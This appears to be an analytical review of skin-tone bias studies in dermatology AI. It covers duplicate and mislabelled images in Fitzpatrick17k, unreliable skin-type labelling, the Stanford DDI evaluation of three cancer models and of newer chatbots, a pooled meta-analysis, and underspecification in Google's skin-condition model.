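Differences in how hard the photographs are to diagnose would not explain the results for skin types III and IV. The network trained on light skin and the one trained on dark skin were tested on the same photographs of those types, so a harder set should have made both do worse. The light-skin network did slightly better on type III, by a margin small enough to be chance, and the dark-skin network did clearly better on type IV.

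Disease remains a confounder because training on types V–VI gives a network more varied examples of the diseases common in those images, and the same diseases may be more common in type IV than in type III. Repeating images of rare conditions during training doesn't add new patients. If the two atlases also differ in their mix of skin types, images of neighboring types may come from the same cameras and clinics. Training set size also complicates comparisons between rows, because the dark-skin network had about 19 images per condition and the light-skin network about 68.

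The random mix gave no advantage to light skin. Type V had the highest accuracy, even though the whole dataset had only about 1,500 images of it, compared with about 4,800 of type II. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a network does worse on skin unlike any it was trained on, but no evidence that it must do worse on a group with a small share of the training images than on a group with a large one.

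### Duplicates and the rerun on cleaned data

Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, found duplicate images in Fitzpatrick17k that could have produced this pattern. They used software to search the dataset for near-identical images and had a person check the 1,425 most similar pairs. About 98% were duplicates, often cropped, mirrored or at a lower resolution, and some photographs appeared as many as ten times.

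Of the 1,425 pairs of copies, 93 had different diagnoses and 803 had different skin types. In the worst cases, one copy was labeled type I and the other type V. If one copy is labeled type II and the other type III, a network trained on types I–II would be tested on type III using a photograph it was trained on. Because most skin-type conflicts were between neighboring types, this leakage would raise accuracy most on the types closest to the training set.

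Groh and colleagues also used the same images both to decide when to stop training and to measure the accuracy they reported, which tends to overstate accuracy. The dataset even contained pictures of plants, animals and microscope slides.

Abhishek and colleagues removed the images that did not show skin. They kept one copy from each group of duplicates whose labels agreed and discarded groups whose labels conflicted, which left 11,394 images. They then repeated the experiments three times each, with separate images for choosing the training settings. The averages were:

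| Trained on | Training images | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types I–II | 5,340 | – | – | 17.2 | 13.2 | 12.2 | 9.3 |
| Types III–IV | 3,312 | 15.1 | 16.4 | – | – | 25.7 | 18.1 |
| Types V–VI | 935 | 7.9 | 9.8 | 13.2 | 20.2 | – | – |
| Random mix | 7,975 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 28.6 | 32.1 | 26.0 |

The pattern held after the duplicates were removed, and both differences grew. The light-skin network now did 4 points better on type III than on type IV, and the dark-skin network did 7 points better on type IV. Most scores also rose, although the training sets had shrunk. Abhishek and colleagues warn against comparing the old and new figures directly, because both the training and test images changed. The three experiments on cleaned data also used different numbers of images, from 7,960 to 10,968, so they may not have covered the same range of skin conditions.

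Accuracy on images that a dermatologist had judged clearly diagnostic fell from 26.7% to 4.7% after cleaning. Abhishek and colleagues attribute the old figure to leakage, since cleaning removed 133 of the 348 test images. Leakage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the original random mix also had duplicates, yet its accuracy rose from 20.2% to 24.1% after cleaning. Clearly diagnostic images should also be easier than average. There may be an error in the new test, or the 215 remaining images may be an unusual sample.

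### Who decides a photograph's skin type

These experiments rely on skin types that people estimated from photographs. The Fitzpatrick scale was devised to describe how skin reacts to sun, which a dermatologist can ask about in a clinic. The dermatologist can also look at the patient's hair, eyes and whole body. A photograph shows part of the body under one light, and disease has often discolored the skin in it.

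Groh, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations*, compared ways of estimating skin type on 320 textbook photographs. Three dermatologists labeled the photographs independently, as did crowds from Scale AI and another company, Centaur Labs. An algorithm also estimated skin type from pixel color. The ranges below cover comparisons with each of the three dermatologists.

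| Compared with a dermatologist | Same type | Within one type | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another dermatologist | 50–55% | 92–94% | 0.84–0.86 |
| Scale AI crowd | 48–58% | 91–94% | 0.86–0.88 |
| Centaur Labs crowd | 38–43% | 79–88% | 0.83–0.88 |
| Algorithm | 27–40% | 69–76% | 0.52–0.57 |

Groh and colleagues conclude that crowds can label large datasets about as reliably as dermatologists if experts review the difficult images. However, the labels in Fitzpatrick17k are probably noisier than the table suggests, because Scale AI typically collected only four per image, compared with at least 378 for each textbook photograph. When the researchers drew small samples from the textbook labels, the correlation with one dermatologist's labels averaged 0.74 for three labels per image and 0.84 for twelve.

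Scale AI's and Centaur's crowds both labeled all of Fitzpatrick17k, and 85% of their labels were within one type of each other. They agreed less on the darkest skin types, where agreement matters most for measuring a gap. Of the 2,168 images that Scale AI's crowd placed in types V–VI, Centaur's placed 1,387 (64%) there, 502 in type IV, and 97 in types I–II. Nobody had examined the patients, so there is no way to tell which crowd was right.

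### How mislabeled skin types shrink a measured gap

Suppose a model detects 90% of cancers on lighter skin and 70% on dark skin, a true gap of 20 percentage points. If only 64% of the images labeled "dark" really show dark skin, the measured sensitivity for that group will be

0.64 × 70% + 0.36 × 90% = 77.2%

If the labels in the lighter group are all correct, the measured gap is 12.8 points. More generally,

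measured gap = true gap × (a − b)

where a is the share of truly dark skin among images labeled dark, and b is its share among images labeled light. A gap that has shrunk this much is also harder to distinguish from chance, and a test would need about 2.4 times as many images to detect it equally reliably.

Many studies leave out the middle types and compare only I–II with V–VI. This makes the light group purer, but type IV images mislabeled as type V stay in the dark group. The formula also assumes that mislabeled images are typical of their true group. If people mostly mislabel dim or blurred photographs, which are also harder for the model, the measured gap could shrink by a different amount than the formula predicts, or even grow.

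Alluhaibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, cites a meta-analysis in which the AUROC was 0.89 for skin types I–III and 0.82 for types IV–VI. If the underlying studies judged skin type from photographs, the true difference may be larger.

Labels describing the disease itself can also vary with skin tone. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* examines the visible features, such as redness and scaling, that dermatologists marked on some Fitzpatrick17k images. After removing duplicates, the researchers compared light and dark skin within the same disease. The odds that a dermatologist had marked redness were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin, while the odds for darkened patches were 6.2 times as high. The odds ratio for redness was similar, at 0.14, when they used Centaur's skin types instead of Scale AI's.

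A network trained on these annotations reproduced the pattern on new images, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for redness. The researchers could not establish how much redness the annotators had missed, because the only other descriptions came from dermatologists looking at the same photographs. They also tried three automatic methods for finding wrong labels, but all three were worse at finding likely omissions of redness than a simple rule based on how often each disease is marked as red. These methods depend on a network that was trained on the questionable labels and may have learned the same omissions.

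### What the Monk scale changes

The Monk Skin Tone scale describes skin color rather than how skin reacts to sun. It has ten tones, five light and five dark (Montoya, Roberts and Sánchez Hidalgo, *Towards Fairness in AI for Melanoma Detection*, 2024). *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites a study by Heldreth and colleagues in which people, particularly those with darker skin, considered the Fitzpatrick categories less inclusive than other scales.

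More categories allow finer distinctions on dark skin, but annotators still disagree about which one to choose. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators using the ten-tone Monk scale chose the same tone for 38.8% of images and came within one tone on 88%. One Monk tone is a narrower margin than one Fitzpatrick type, so these figures are not necessarily worse than those for dermatologists. Montoya and colleagues report that in *Skin Deep* (2023), agreement also changed with the order in which the tones appeared and with whether the image included a face or a skin lesion.

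The Monk scale also doesn't remove the effect of lighting. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* compared ratings from whole-body photographs with ratings made in person. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.66 for photographs taken with cross-polarized light, which reduces glare, and 0.61 for those taken in white light. Ratings from the white-light photographs averaged 0.70 steps lighter than the in-person ratings.

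Agreement was worst on the soles of the feet, with a kappa of about 0.4. Soles are a typical site of acral lentiginous melanoma, so it may be especially hard to tell from close-ups of this cancer which patients have dark skin.

### Measuring color from pixels

The individual typology angle (ITA), which Shabu and colleagues used to select images of dark skin, is calculated from the color of healthy-skin pixels rather than judged by a person. It equals (180/π) × arctan((L* − 50) / b*), where L* is lightness and b* is positive for yellowish colors and negative for bluish ones. *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (2019) used ITA because it tracks melanin closely and is simple to compute from an image.

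Measuring skin tone works best with an instrument that supplies its own light. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, researchers used a spectrophotometer to take four readings from the back of each patient's hand, avoiding pigmented marks. But in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) measured the foreheads of 52 people and found that individual typology angle (ITA) readings differed between devices.

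The color of skin in a photograph depends on the color and strength of the light as well as on the skin itself. Skin with L* = 65 and b* = 15 has an ITA of 45°. If a dim exposure lowers L* to 55, the ITA falls to 18°. If a yellowish bulb raises b* to 25 instead, the ITA falls to 31°. Under one set of cutoffs that Groh and colleagues tested in 2021, the same skin would be labeled type II at 45°, type III at 31° and type V at 18°. Under a second set, which they fitted to Fitzpatrick17k, it would be labeled type III at 18°.

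Choosing which pixels to measure causes further errors. Groh and colleagues describe a skin-finding filter that failed to exclude white underwear from photographs of dark-skinned people, which made their skin seem lighter. On Fitzpatrick17k, the best combination of filter and cutoffs estimated a skin type within one type of Scale AI's label for 70% of images, while the worst did so for 46%.

Other datasets show similar problems. *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023) applied four published ITA methods to the same ISIC images and found high disagreement among them. *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions* (Alipour, Burke and Courtney, 2026) found that ITA values for different Fitzpatrick types overlapped substantially in PAD-UFES-20, the Brazilian smartphone collection. In dermoscopic images, the lesion fills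 much of the frame, and its pigment can dominate the measurement, according to *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026). An audit that uses ITA to sort images by skin tone may therefore partly sort them by lighting or disease.

### Rare tones within a large group

People correctly placed in the same skin tone category can still differ in skin tone. Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, treated skin tone as continuous. They masked the lesions and hair in HAM10000's dermoscopic images and calculated the individual typology angle (ITA) of each remaining pixel. They then measured how far each image's distribution of angles was from the typical distribution in the training data.

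When skin type was assigned by individual typology angle (ITA), 80% of the 1,980 test images showed type I skin. Within that group, the estimated accuracy of three networks fell by about 20%, 12% and 10% as the angle rose from 60° to 120°. Few training images had angles above 90°. A single average for type I would hide this decline. Paxton and colleagues conclude that people with rare skin tones can be at risk of worse results even within a well-represented group.

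However, the extreme angles may not describe people's skin. The formula gives an angle above 90° only if the program uses an arctangent that accounts for the sign of b*, and then only for bluish pixels. The bluish color more likely comes from the lighting, the camera or later editing than from the skin itself. Paxton and colleagues acknowledge that digital adjustments to brightness and hue in HAM10000 may have distorted skin tones. An unusual color might also indicate which source an image came from, and Alloula and colleagues found that leaving one source out of fine-tuning reduced accuracy on images from that source. The study is stronger evidence that averages can hide poor results for unusual images than for people with unusual skin tones.

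Paxton and colleagues attribute the disparities mainly to shortages of training images, but their evidence is mixed. The networks were less accurate on type I (about 84%) than on types II–IV (between 88% and 95%), even though type I had by far the most images. The correlation between accuracy and the number of training images with similar tones also varied by network. With one measure of similarity, it was 0.95 for one and −0.74 for another.

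The researchers also tried giving images with rare tones more weight during training. This reduced the decline within type I under nearly every measure of similarity for one network, but under only some for the other two. The test included 12 images of type V and four of type VI, too few to show much about dark skin. When the researchers instead weighted images by skin-type category, one network's accuracy on type VI rose from 25% to 75%, or from one correct image to three.

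## Three published models tested on the Diverse Dermatology Images

The Fitzpatrick17k experiments relied on diagnoses of uncertain origin and on skin types that people estimated from photographs. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, used biopsies and clinic records instead. They tested three skin-cancer models on Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 photographs of biopsied lesions they collected at Stanford University. They write that no earlier public benchmark had biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin.

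### How the team built the dataset

Stanford's clinics photograph every lesion they biopsy, usually with a clinic smartphone from about six inches away. The team searched records from 2010 to 2020 for biopsied patients who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino, and took each diagnosis from the pathology report. Two dermatologists assigned skin types using notes from the in-person visit, any photograph of the patient, and the picture of the lesion. Their labels differed from the clinic's notes in less than 1% of cases.

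For each lesion on dark skin, the team looked for one on light skin with the same diagnosis. The two patients had to be the same sex and no more than ten years apart in age, and their diagnoses no more than three years apart, because phone cameras were improving. If no lesion met all these conditions, the team accepted one from a similar category, such as a different non-melanoma skin cancer. This kept the ratio of cancers to benign lesions the same in both groups. Patients with skin types III–IV formed a third group, which the team did not match to the others.

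| Skin type | Photographs | Benign lesions | Cancers | Cancers of a common kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 208 | 159 | 49 | 42 |
| III–IV | 241 | 167 | 74 | 65 |
| V–VI | 207 | 159 | 48 | 16 |

The last column shows a weakness in the matching. Two-thirds of the cancers on dark skin were uncommon diseases, compared with one in seven on light skin. The team generally called a disease uncommon if fewer than 1 in 10,000 people develop it. Examples in DDI are Kaposi sarcoma and mycosis fungoides, a skin lymphoma. The two groups have almost the same number of cancers but very different kinds, so comparing them measures the effect of disease as well as skin tone.

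DDI is also harder than an ordinary clinic's caseload. Doctors rarely biopsy obviously harmless lesions, so the benign lesions in DDI are mostly ones that had worried someone. Poor photography is a less likely problem, because three dermatologists rated the photographs of light and dark skin about equally good. The photographs show 570 patients, none of them Asian (Stanford University). The same group later tried to fill this gap with DDI-2, a collection of 665 photographs of Asian patients in the United States (Stanford University).

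### What the three models did

ModelDerm was already available to anyone online. Its developers had trained it mainly on ordinary photographs of white and Asian patients. The Stanford team trained the other two models themselves. They trained DeepDerm, which follows the design of a well-known 2017 skin-cancer classifier, on five sources of clinical and dermoscopic images, mostly of white patients. The third model has the same design, but they trained it only on HAM10000's dermoscopic images.

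The table gives each model's AUROC, with 95% confidence intervals for the two matched groups.

| Model | Its original test | All of DDI | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 (0.55–0.73) | 0.55 (0.46–0.64) |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 (0.50–0.71) | 0.50 (0.41–0.58) |
| HAM10000 model | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 (0.63–0.79) | 0.57 (0.48–0.67) |

All three models scored 0.20 to 0.30 lower on DDI's light-skinned patients than on their original test data, so the largest drop has little to do with dark skin. The difficulty of the lesions probably explains part of it, since three dermatologists who judged the same photographs scored only 0.75 on light skin. For the HAM10000 model, the change from dermoscopic images to ordinary photographs is another likely cause.

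Every model also had a lower AUROC on dark skin than on light skin, by 0.09, 0.11 and 0.15. All three intervals for dark skin include 0.5, so the test gives no firm evidence that any of the models did better there than guessing. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the HAM10000 model's gap between 0.03 and 0.27, which is fairly clear evidence of a difference. The intervals for the other two models' gaps extend slightly below zero, so their AUROC results are only suggestive.

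The gaps in sensitivity were larger. ModelDerm detected 20 of the 49 cancers on light skin (41%) and 6 of the 48 on dark skin (12%). DeepDerm detected 34 (69%) and 11 (23%) of the same cancers. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0025 for ModelDerm and p = 0.000006 for DeepDerm).

### Thresholds carried over from other data

The team set the thresholds for calling a lesion malignant on the models' original data, as a company would before selling a product, and did not adjust them for DDI. They chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which balances sensitivity against positive predictive value (PPV):

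F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

The HAM10000 model's threshold transferred badly to DDI. The model caught 68% of cancers in its original test but only 6% on DDI, about 10 of 171, and called nearly everything benign. Yet it had the highest AUROC of the three models on DDI. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the lesions. If every score falls by the same amount when the kind of image changes, the ranking stays the same, but few lesions reach the old threshold. The model's sensitivity was 2% on light skin and 6% on dark skin, so a check that only compared sensitivity between the groups would have found little difference, even though the model missed nearly all the cancers in both.

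Thresholds also help explain why the other two models' gaps were so much larger in sensitivity than in AUROC. DeepDerm flagged 69% of the cancers and 62% of the benign lesions on light skin, but only 23% of the cancers and 32% of the benign lesions on dark skin. It gave lower scores to both kinds of lesion on dark skin, so fewer of them crossed the threshold. Its balanced accuracy was about 54% on light skin and 46% on dark skin, a gap of 8 points, compared with 46 points in sensitivity. ModelDerm's gap was 28 points in sensitivity but about 7 in balanced accuracy.

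The missed cancers still matter, because a patient with a missed melanoma doesn't benefit from other people having fewer false alarms. A separate, lower threshold for dark skin would help DeepDerm catch more of these cancers, but with an AUROC of 0.50 the model would be just as likely to flag benign lesions. Changing the threshold can correct for scores that are uniformly too low, but it doesn't improve how well the model ranks cancers above benign lesions.

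### Dermatologists' labels

To test how accurate labels based only on photographs are, the team asked three dermatologists, with 5, 9 and 27 years of experience, to judge whether each DDI lesion was benign or malignant without seeing the patient's history or biopsy result.

By majority vote, they detected 84% of the cancers on light skin and 40% of those on dark skin. They correctly classified 60% of the benign lesions on light skin and 79% on dark skin. These figures come from the preprint's supplementary table. The main text gives sensitivities of 72% and 59%, but the p value beside them (0.0000088) fits the table's figures and is far too small for a 13-point difference between groups of this size.

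If the majority vote had served as the training label, 29 of the 48 cancers on dark skin would have been labeled benign, compared with 8 of the 49 on light skin. A network trained on such labels would learn to classify many cancers on dark skin as benign, and a test scored against the same labels would count those mistakes as correct. Daneshjou and colleagues cite a study by Hekler and colleagues in which a melanoma classifier trained on dermatologists' labels did significantly worse than one trained on biopsy results.

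Three people judging photographs are a small sample, and Daneshjou and colleagues say the results do not describe dermatologists in general. A gap between light and dark skin can also occur without label errors. The model trained on HAM10000 had the largest difference in AUROC between the two groups, even though a biopsy had confirmed every cancer in that dataset.

### Common diseases only

Because the cancers on dark skin were so often uncommon, the team repeated the analysis on the 564 photographs of common diseases.

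| | AUROC, light skin | AUROC, dark skin | Sensitivity, light skin | Sensitivity, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.68 | 0.70 | 45% | 25% |
| DeepDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 71% | 31% |
| HAM10000 model | 0.75 | 0.62 | 2% | 6% |
| Three dermatologists | 0.80 | 0.81 | 93% | 62% |

The AUROC gap disappeared for ModelDerm and for the dermatologists, but most of it remained for the other two models. Daneshjou and colleagues note that ModelDerm's training images covered a wider range of skin tones than the other two models' did. This is consistent with missing skin tones causing the gap, although ModelDerm also differs from the others in its design and in how heavily its developers relied on ordinary photographs.

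The dermatologists ranked common lesions equally well on light and dark skin but missed more cancers on dark skin because they were less inclined to call a lesion there malignant. ModelDerm's results follow the same pattern. In both cases, the remaining gap seems to come from the threshold for calling a lesion malignant, though it is hard to be sure with so few cancers.

Only 16 cancers on dark skin remain in this analysis. DeepDerm detected five of them, so the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity is 14% to 56%. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), an earlier version of the study with 440 photographs, reports that the difference in sensitivity on common diseases was statistically significant for DeepDerm (p = 0.007) but not for ModelDerm (p = 0.11).

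The counts allow a rough estimate of how much the uncommon cancers contributed to the original gaps. Suppose the dark-skin group had the same proportions of common and uncommon cancers as the light-skin group, and each model kept its dark-skin sensitivity for each kind. ModelDerm's overall sensitivity on dark skin would then rise from 12% to 22%, shrinking its gap from 28 points to 18. DeepDerm's would rise from 23% to 29%, shrinking its gap from 46 points to 40. By this estimate, uncommon cancers explain about a third of ModelDerm's gap and a seventh of DeepDerm's.

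The groups are imperfectly matched even among common diseases. The team counted every melanoma as common, even the acral lentiginous type, so the two groups may have had different types of melanoma. The cancers may also have differed in how advanced they were or where on the body they grew.

### Why the original tests missed these failures

DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model had scored 0.88 and 0.92 on a random fifth of the same collections that supplied their training images. Such a test estimates how well a model will do on more images like its training images. Because the collections contained mostly white patients and common cancers, poor results on other patients and diseases could have little effect on the overall score.

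Developers could not easily have checked such models for a gap between light and dark skin. DeepDerm's training data did not label skin type, so they could not calculate its results separately for each group. There was also no public set of biopsied cancers on dark skin to test it on, so a developer would have had to search a hospital's records, as the Stanford team did.

The original tests also used the same data to choose the threshold and to measure performance. A threshold chosen this way always looks suitable because it is the best one for those images. Only a test on images from elsewhere could have shown that the HAM10000 model would classify nearly every photographed cancer as benign.

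According to *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, DeepDerm had the lowest AUROC of the three models, even though its training data included images from the same sites as DDI. Training on images from those sites did not prepare the model for DDI's more ambiguous lesions or for patients unlike those it was trained on.

### Attempts to close the gap

The team first tried to make DeepDerm fairer without giving it new images, by retraining it with three "robust" methods. These are meant to make a network work equally well on several groups within its training data. GroupDRO minimizes the error on the group with the highest error. CORAL penalizes the network when its internal representations of different groups have different averages or spreads. CDANN adds a second network that predicts which group an image came from, and trains DeepDerm to make that prediction harder.

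All three methods require predefined groups. Without skin type labels, the team grouped the images by their five sources and split each source into benign and malignant. They assumed that the mix of skin tones varied between sources.

They then fine-tuned two of the three models on DDI. They could not fine-tune ModelDerm because it was available only as an online service. They randomly split the photographs into 60% for training, 20% for choosing the best version of each model and 20% for testing. Each part had the same mix of skin tones and of benign and malignant lesions. They did this for 20 different random splits and averaged the results.

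| Model and training | AUROC, light skin | AUROC, dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm, original | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| DeepDerm with CDANN | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| DeepDerm with CORAL | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| DeepDerm with GroupDRO | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| DeepDerm, fine-tuned on DDI | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 model, original | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| HAM10000 model, fine-tuned on DDI | 0.74 | 0.77 |

None of the robust methods reduced the gap, but fine-tuning removed it in both models. Daneshjou and colleagues conclude that the problem was a lack of diverse training data rather than the training method. The fine-tuning result supports this conclusion, but the failure of the robust methods is weaker evidence. Making DeepDerm equally accurate across all five sources would have done little for dark skin if nearly all the patients in them had light skin. The experiment shows that source is a poor substitute for skin type, but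 it did not test the same methods with real skin-type labels and a reasonable number of dark-skin images.

Fine-tuning worked even though each training set had only about 124 photographs of dark skin, of which about 29 showed cancer. The HAM10000 model gained 0.20 on dark skin and 0.02 on light skin, so almost all the benefit went to the group that its original data lacked. This is the study's best evidence that the gap is not inherent to dark skin or to the networks.

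It is less clear which part of the new data helped. The DDI photographs added dark skin, uncommon cancers and biopsied lesions photographed at Stanford to the training data together. Because two-thirds of the cancers on dark skin were uncommon, learning to recognize those diseases would raise the models' scores on dark skin even if skin tone made no difference. Fine-tuning on the light-skin photographs alone, then testing on dark skin, would help separate these explanations.

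The test was also small, with only about ten cancers on dark skin in each test set. Averaging over 20 random splits reduces the effect of chance in any one split, but all 20 use the same 48 cancers, so the averages are little help in judging how results would vary with new patients. Some patients contributed more than one photograph, so a random split by image could have put the same patient in both the training and test sets.

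Every photograph came from Stanford's clinics, so the study shows only that fine-tuning can close the gap there. A hospital with different cameras, diseases and biopsy practices might need its own images. The fine-tuned models also beat the three dermatologists on dark skin, where the dermatologists' AUROC was 0.62. That result has the same limit, because the models had been fine-tuned on other cases from the same clinics and the dermatologists had not seen those cases.

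### A pooled estimate of the gap

In *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, Tjiu and Lu (2025) identified 18 studies of AI for diagnosing skin lesions and combined results from six of them to estimate the typical performance gap between lighter and darker skin. The pooled AUROC was 0.89 for skin types I–III and 0.82 for types IV–VI, the same figures that Alluhaibi cites. The difference of 0.07 was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

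This pooled estimate has serious problems, although pooling should make it more reliable than a single study of 97 cancers in two matched groups. Tjiu and Lu list the DDI study, one of the six they pooled, as a test of a ResNet-50 network on 1,850 images with an AUROC of 0.90. DDI has 656 images, the study's overall AUROCs were between 0.56 and 0.67, and the two models that the Stanford team trained used Inception V3. Tjiu and Lu also include another of the six, by Tschandl and colleagues, in the AUROC comparison, even though they note elsewhere that it reported only accuracy.

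The skin types are also uncertain. When a study did not report them, Tjiu and Lu's rules let them infer skin type from descriptions such as "Asian" or, in some cases, from the country of the study. They mark two of the six studies as using such a proxy for skin tone. An inferred skin type may be wrong for many patients, and diseases, cameras and doctors also differ between countries. The review does not adjust the comparison for the mix of diseases.

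The pooled difference is in the same direction as the original DDI results, but it does not independently confirm them because the pooled data include the DDI study. Given the errors in the entries, 0.07 is best treated as a rough indication that published gaps tend to favor lighter skin. A clinic could not use it to correct for the gap in a particular product.

### Newer models on the same photographs

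In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) tested two newer systems, the general chatbots ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on all 656 DDI photographs. They asked each chatbot for the three most likely diagnoses for each photograph. A chatbot scored 3 points if the biopsy diagnosis came first in its list, 2 if second, 1 if third and 0 if absent.

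Both did much worse on cancers on dark skin. Again, the kinds of cancer may be responsible. The table compares the actual average scores with the scores a chatbot would get if it never named an uncommon cancer and did equally well on common cancers on every skin tone. The calculation starts from the light-skin score.

| Average score on cancers | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
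| Gemini, actual | 2.10 | 2.09 | 0.65 |
| Gemini, from disease mix alone | 2.10 | 2.15 | 0.82 |
| ChatGPT, actual | 1.37 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| ChatGPT, from disease mix alone | 1.37 | 1.40 | 0.53 |

The assumption is extreme, since a chatbot would probably name some of the uncommon cancers. Still, the close match means the large drop on dark skin could come almost entirely from the cancers in that group. Scores for each diagnosis would show whether it does, and Bhagwat and colleagues recommend that future studies identify which diagnoses cause the difference. On benign lesions, ChatGPT's average was slightly higher on dark skin (1.02) than on light skin (0.78), but the difference was not significant.

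Telling the chatbots the patient's skin type did not significantly improve their diagnoses. This is some evidence against the idea that the models merely fail to take skin tone into account, but a line of text may be a poor way to change how a model interprets a photograph.

A model designed for fairness also performed poorly on DDI. In *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system that estimates the patient's skin tone and uses it to choose which parts of the network process the image. They added 8,220 images of disease on Black skin to its training data. On DDI, its accuracy was 7.1% in the skin-tone group where it did worst, compared with 1.4% on dark skin for LLaVA-Med, a general medical model. Shen and colleagues call this a fivefold improvement, but their system was still wrong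 about 93% of the patients in that group, too often to be of any use to them.

Other recent results do not show a consistent disadvantage for dark skin. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested four networks on DDI and found gaps between skin tones with no consistent direction, though they consider the test too small for firm conclusions. In *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 460 biopsied lesions from Milk10K, another public collection, with 92 in each of five skin-tone groups. When the model was given dermoscopic images and allowed three diagnoses, one of them was correct for 70% of lesions in the darkest group and 66% in the lightest.

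The contrast with ChatGPT 5.2's results on DDI suggests that a measured gap depends on the test images as well as the model, but the two tests differ in more than their patients. Milk10K pairs dermoscopic images with close-up photographs. Its darkest group also may not be comparable to DDI's, because Milk10K had only six lesions in its darkest category and Frederickson and colleagues merged them with the next category before drawing their sample.

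## Google's skin-condition model retrained ten times and moved to Colombia

The Stanford team tested finished models on new patients. Researchers at Google retrained a network for diagnosing skin conditions from different random starts, and tested a similar network in Colombia. Both changes altered how accuracy varied between groups of patients, which a single test on the original US data could not have revealed.

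### The model and its first patients

*A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that takes one to six photographs of a patient's skin, along with facts such as age, symptoms and past illnesses, and returns a ranked list of diagnoses. The system covers 26 common conditions, including acne, eczema and melanoma, and has a 27th class for everything else. It predates the foundation models that many developers now start from.

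The data came from a US teledermatology practice in which 17 clinics in two states sent photographs to remote dermatologists. Liu and colleagues developed the system on 14,021 cases from 2010 to 2017 and tested it on 3,756 later cases from 2017 and 2018. Panels of dermatologists determined the correct diagnoses from the photographs and notes, without biopsies. When a second panel of three judged 620 of the test cases, its leading diagnosis matched the first panel's 73% of the time.

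The system's first diagnosis matched the panel's in 71% of test cases (top-1 accuracy), and one of its first three matched in 93% (top-3 accuracy). On 963 cases chosen to include more of the rarer conditions, its top-1 accuracy was 67%, compared with 63% for dermatologists and 45% for primary care doctors.

| Skin type | Development cases | Test cases | Top-1 accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
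| I | 36 (0.3%) | 9 | 56% (22–89%) |
| II | 2,419 (17.3%) | 383 | 69% (64–74%) |
| III | 5,768 (41.1%) | 2,412 | 72% (70–74%) |
| IV | 4,457 (31.8%) | 724 | 71% (68–75%) |
| V | 456 (3.3%) | 101 | 79% (71–87%) |
| VI | 41 (0.3%) | 1 | – |

Nothing in the table suggests that the system did worse on dark skin, but only 102 test cases showed dark skin. At least ten of the 26 conditions did not occur among the type V cases, so the test did not measure how well the system recognizes them on dark skin. In their main text, Liu and colleagues discussed only types II–IV, each of which made up at least 5% of the test set.

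The skin types are uncertain because three trained raters judged them from photographs. The share of cases labeled type IV fell from 32% to 19% between the two periods, although the practice was the same. Either the patients had changed or the raters had applied the scale differently.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on later cases from the same practice. They call this split by date "arguably a form of external validation," and it does test whether the system still works a year or so later, but they acknowledge that they had no completely external data.

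### Ten copies of one network

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares ten trained copies of this model that had the same design and training data and differed only in the random starting values of the layers used for fine-tuning. Their overall accuracy was similar, but accuracy on individual skin types varied more from copy to copy, particularly for types II and IV. Some copies would have seemed fairer than others on this test set.

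D'Amour and colleagues attribute such differences to underspecification. A problem is underspecified when many solutions fit it equally well, as many pairs of numbers satisfy x + y = 10. A network has so many adjustable numbers that very different settings can give nearly the same accuracy on images like those it was trained on, but different results on other images. Ordinary training only minimizes overall error, so it doesn't favor any one of these settings over another, and the random starting values can determine which one it reaches.

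Other flaws come from the data and tend to appear in every copy. D'Amour and colleagues cite a study by Winkler and colleagues in which a skin-lesion network relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. Using the ink improved the network's score on similar images, so retraining from a new random start would be unlikely to remove the problem. Comparing copies can therefore expose flaws that vary between them, but not a flaw they all share, such as a tendency to miss the same cancers on dark skin.

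The copies' accuracies will also vary more by chance in a small group than in a large one. Suppose that for any two copies, only one is right in 15% of cases. Chance alone would then typically make their accuracies differ by about 0.6 percentage points over 4,000 cases, 1.4 points over 798 and 3.7 points over 109.

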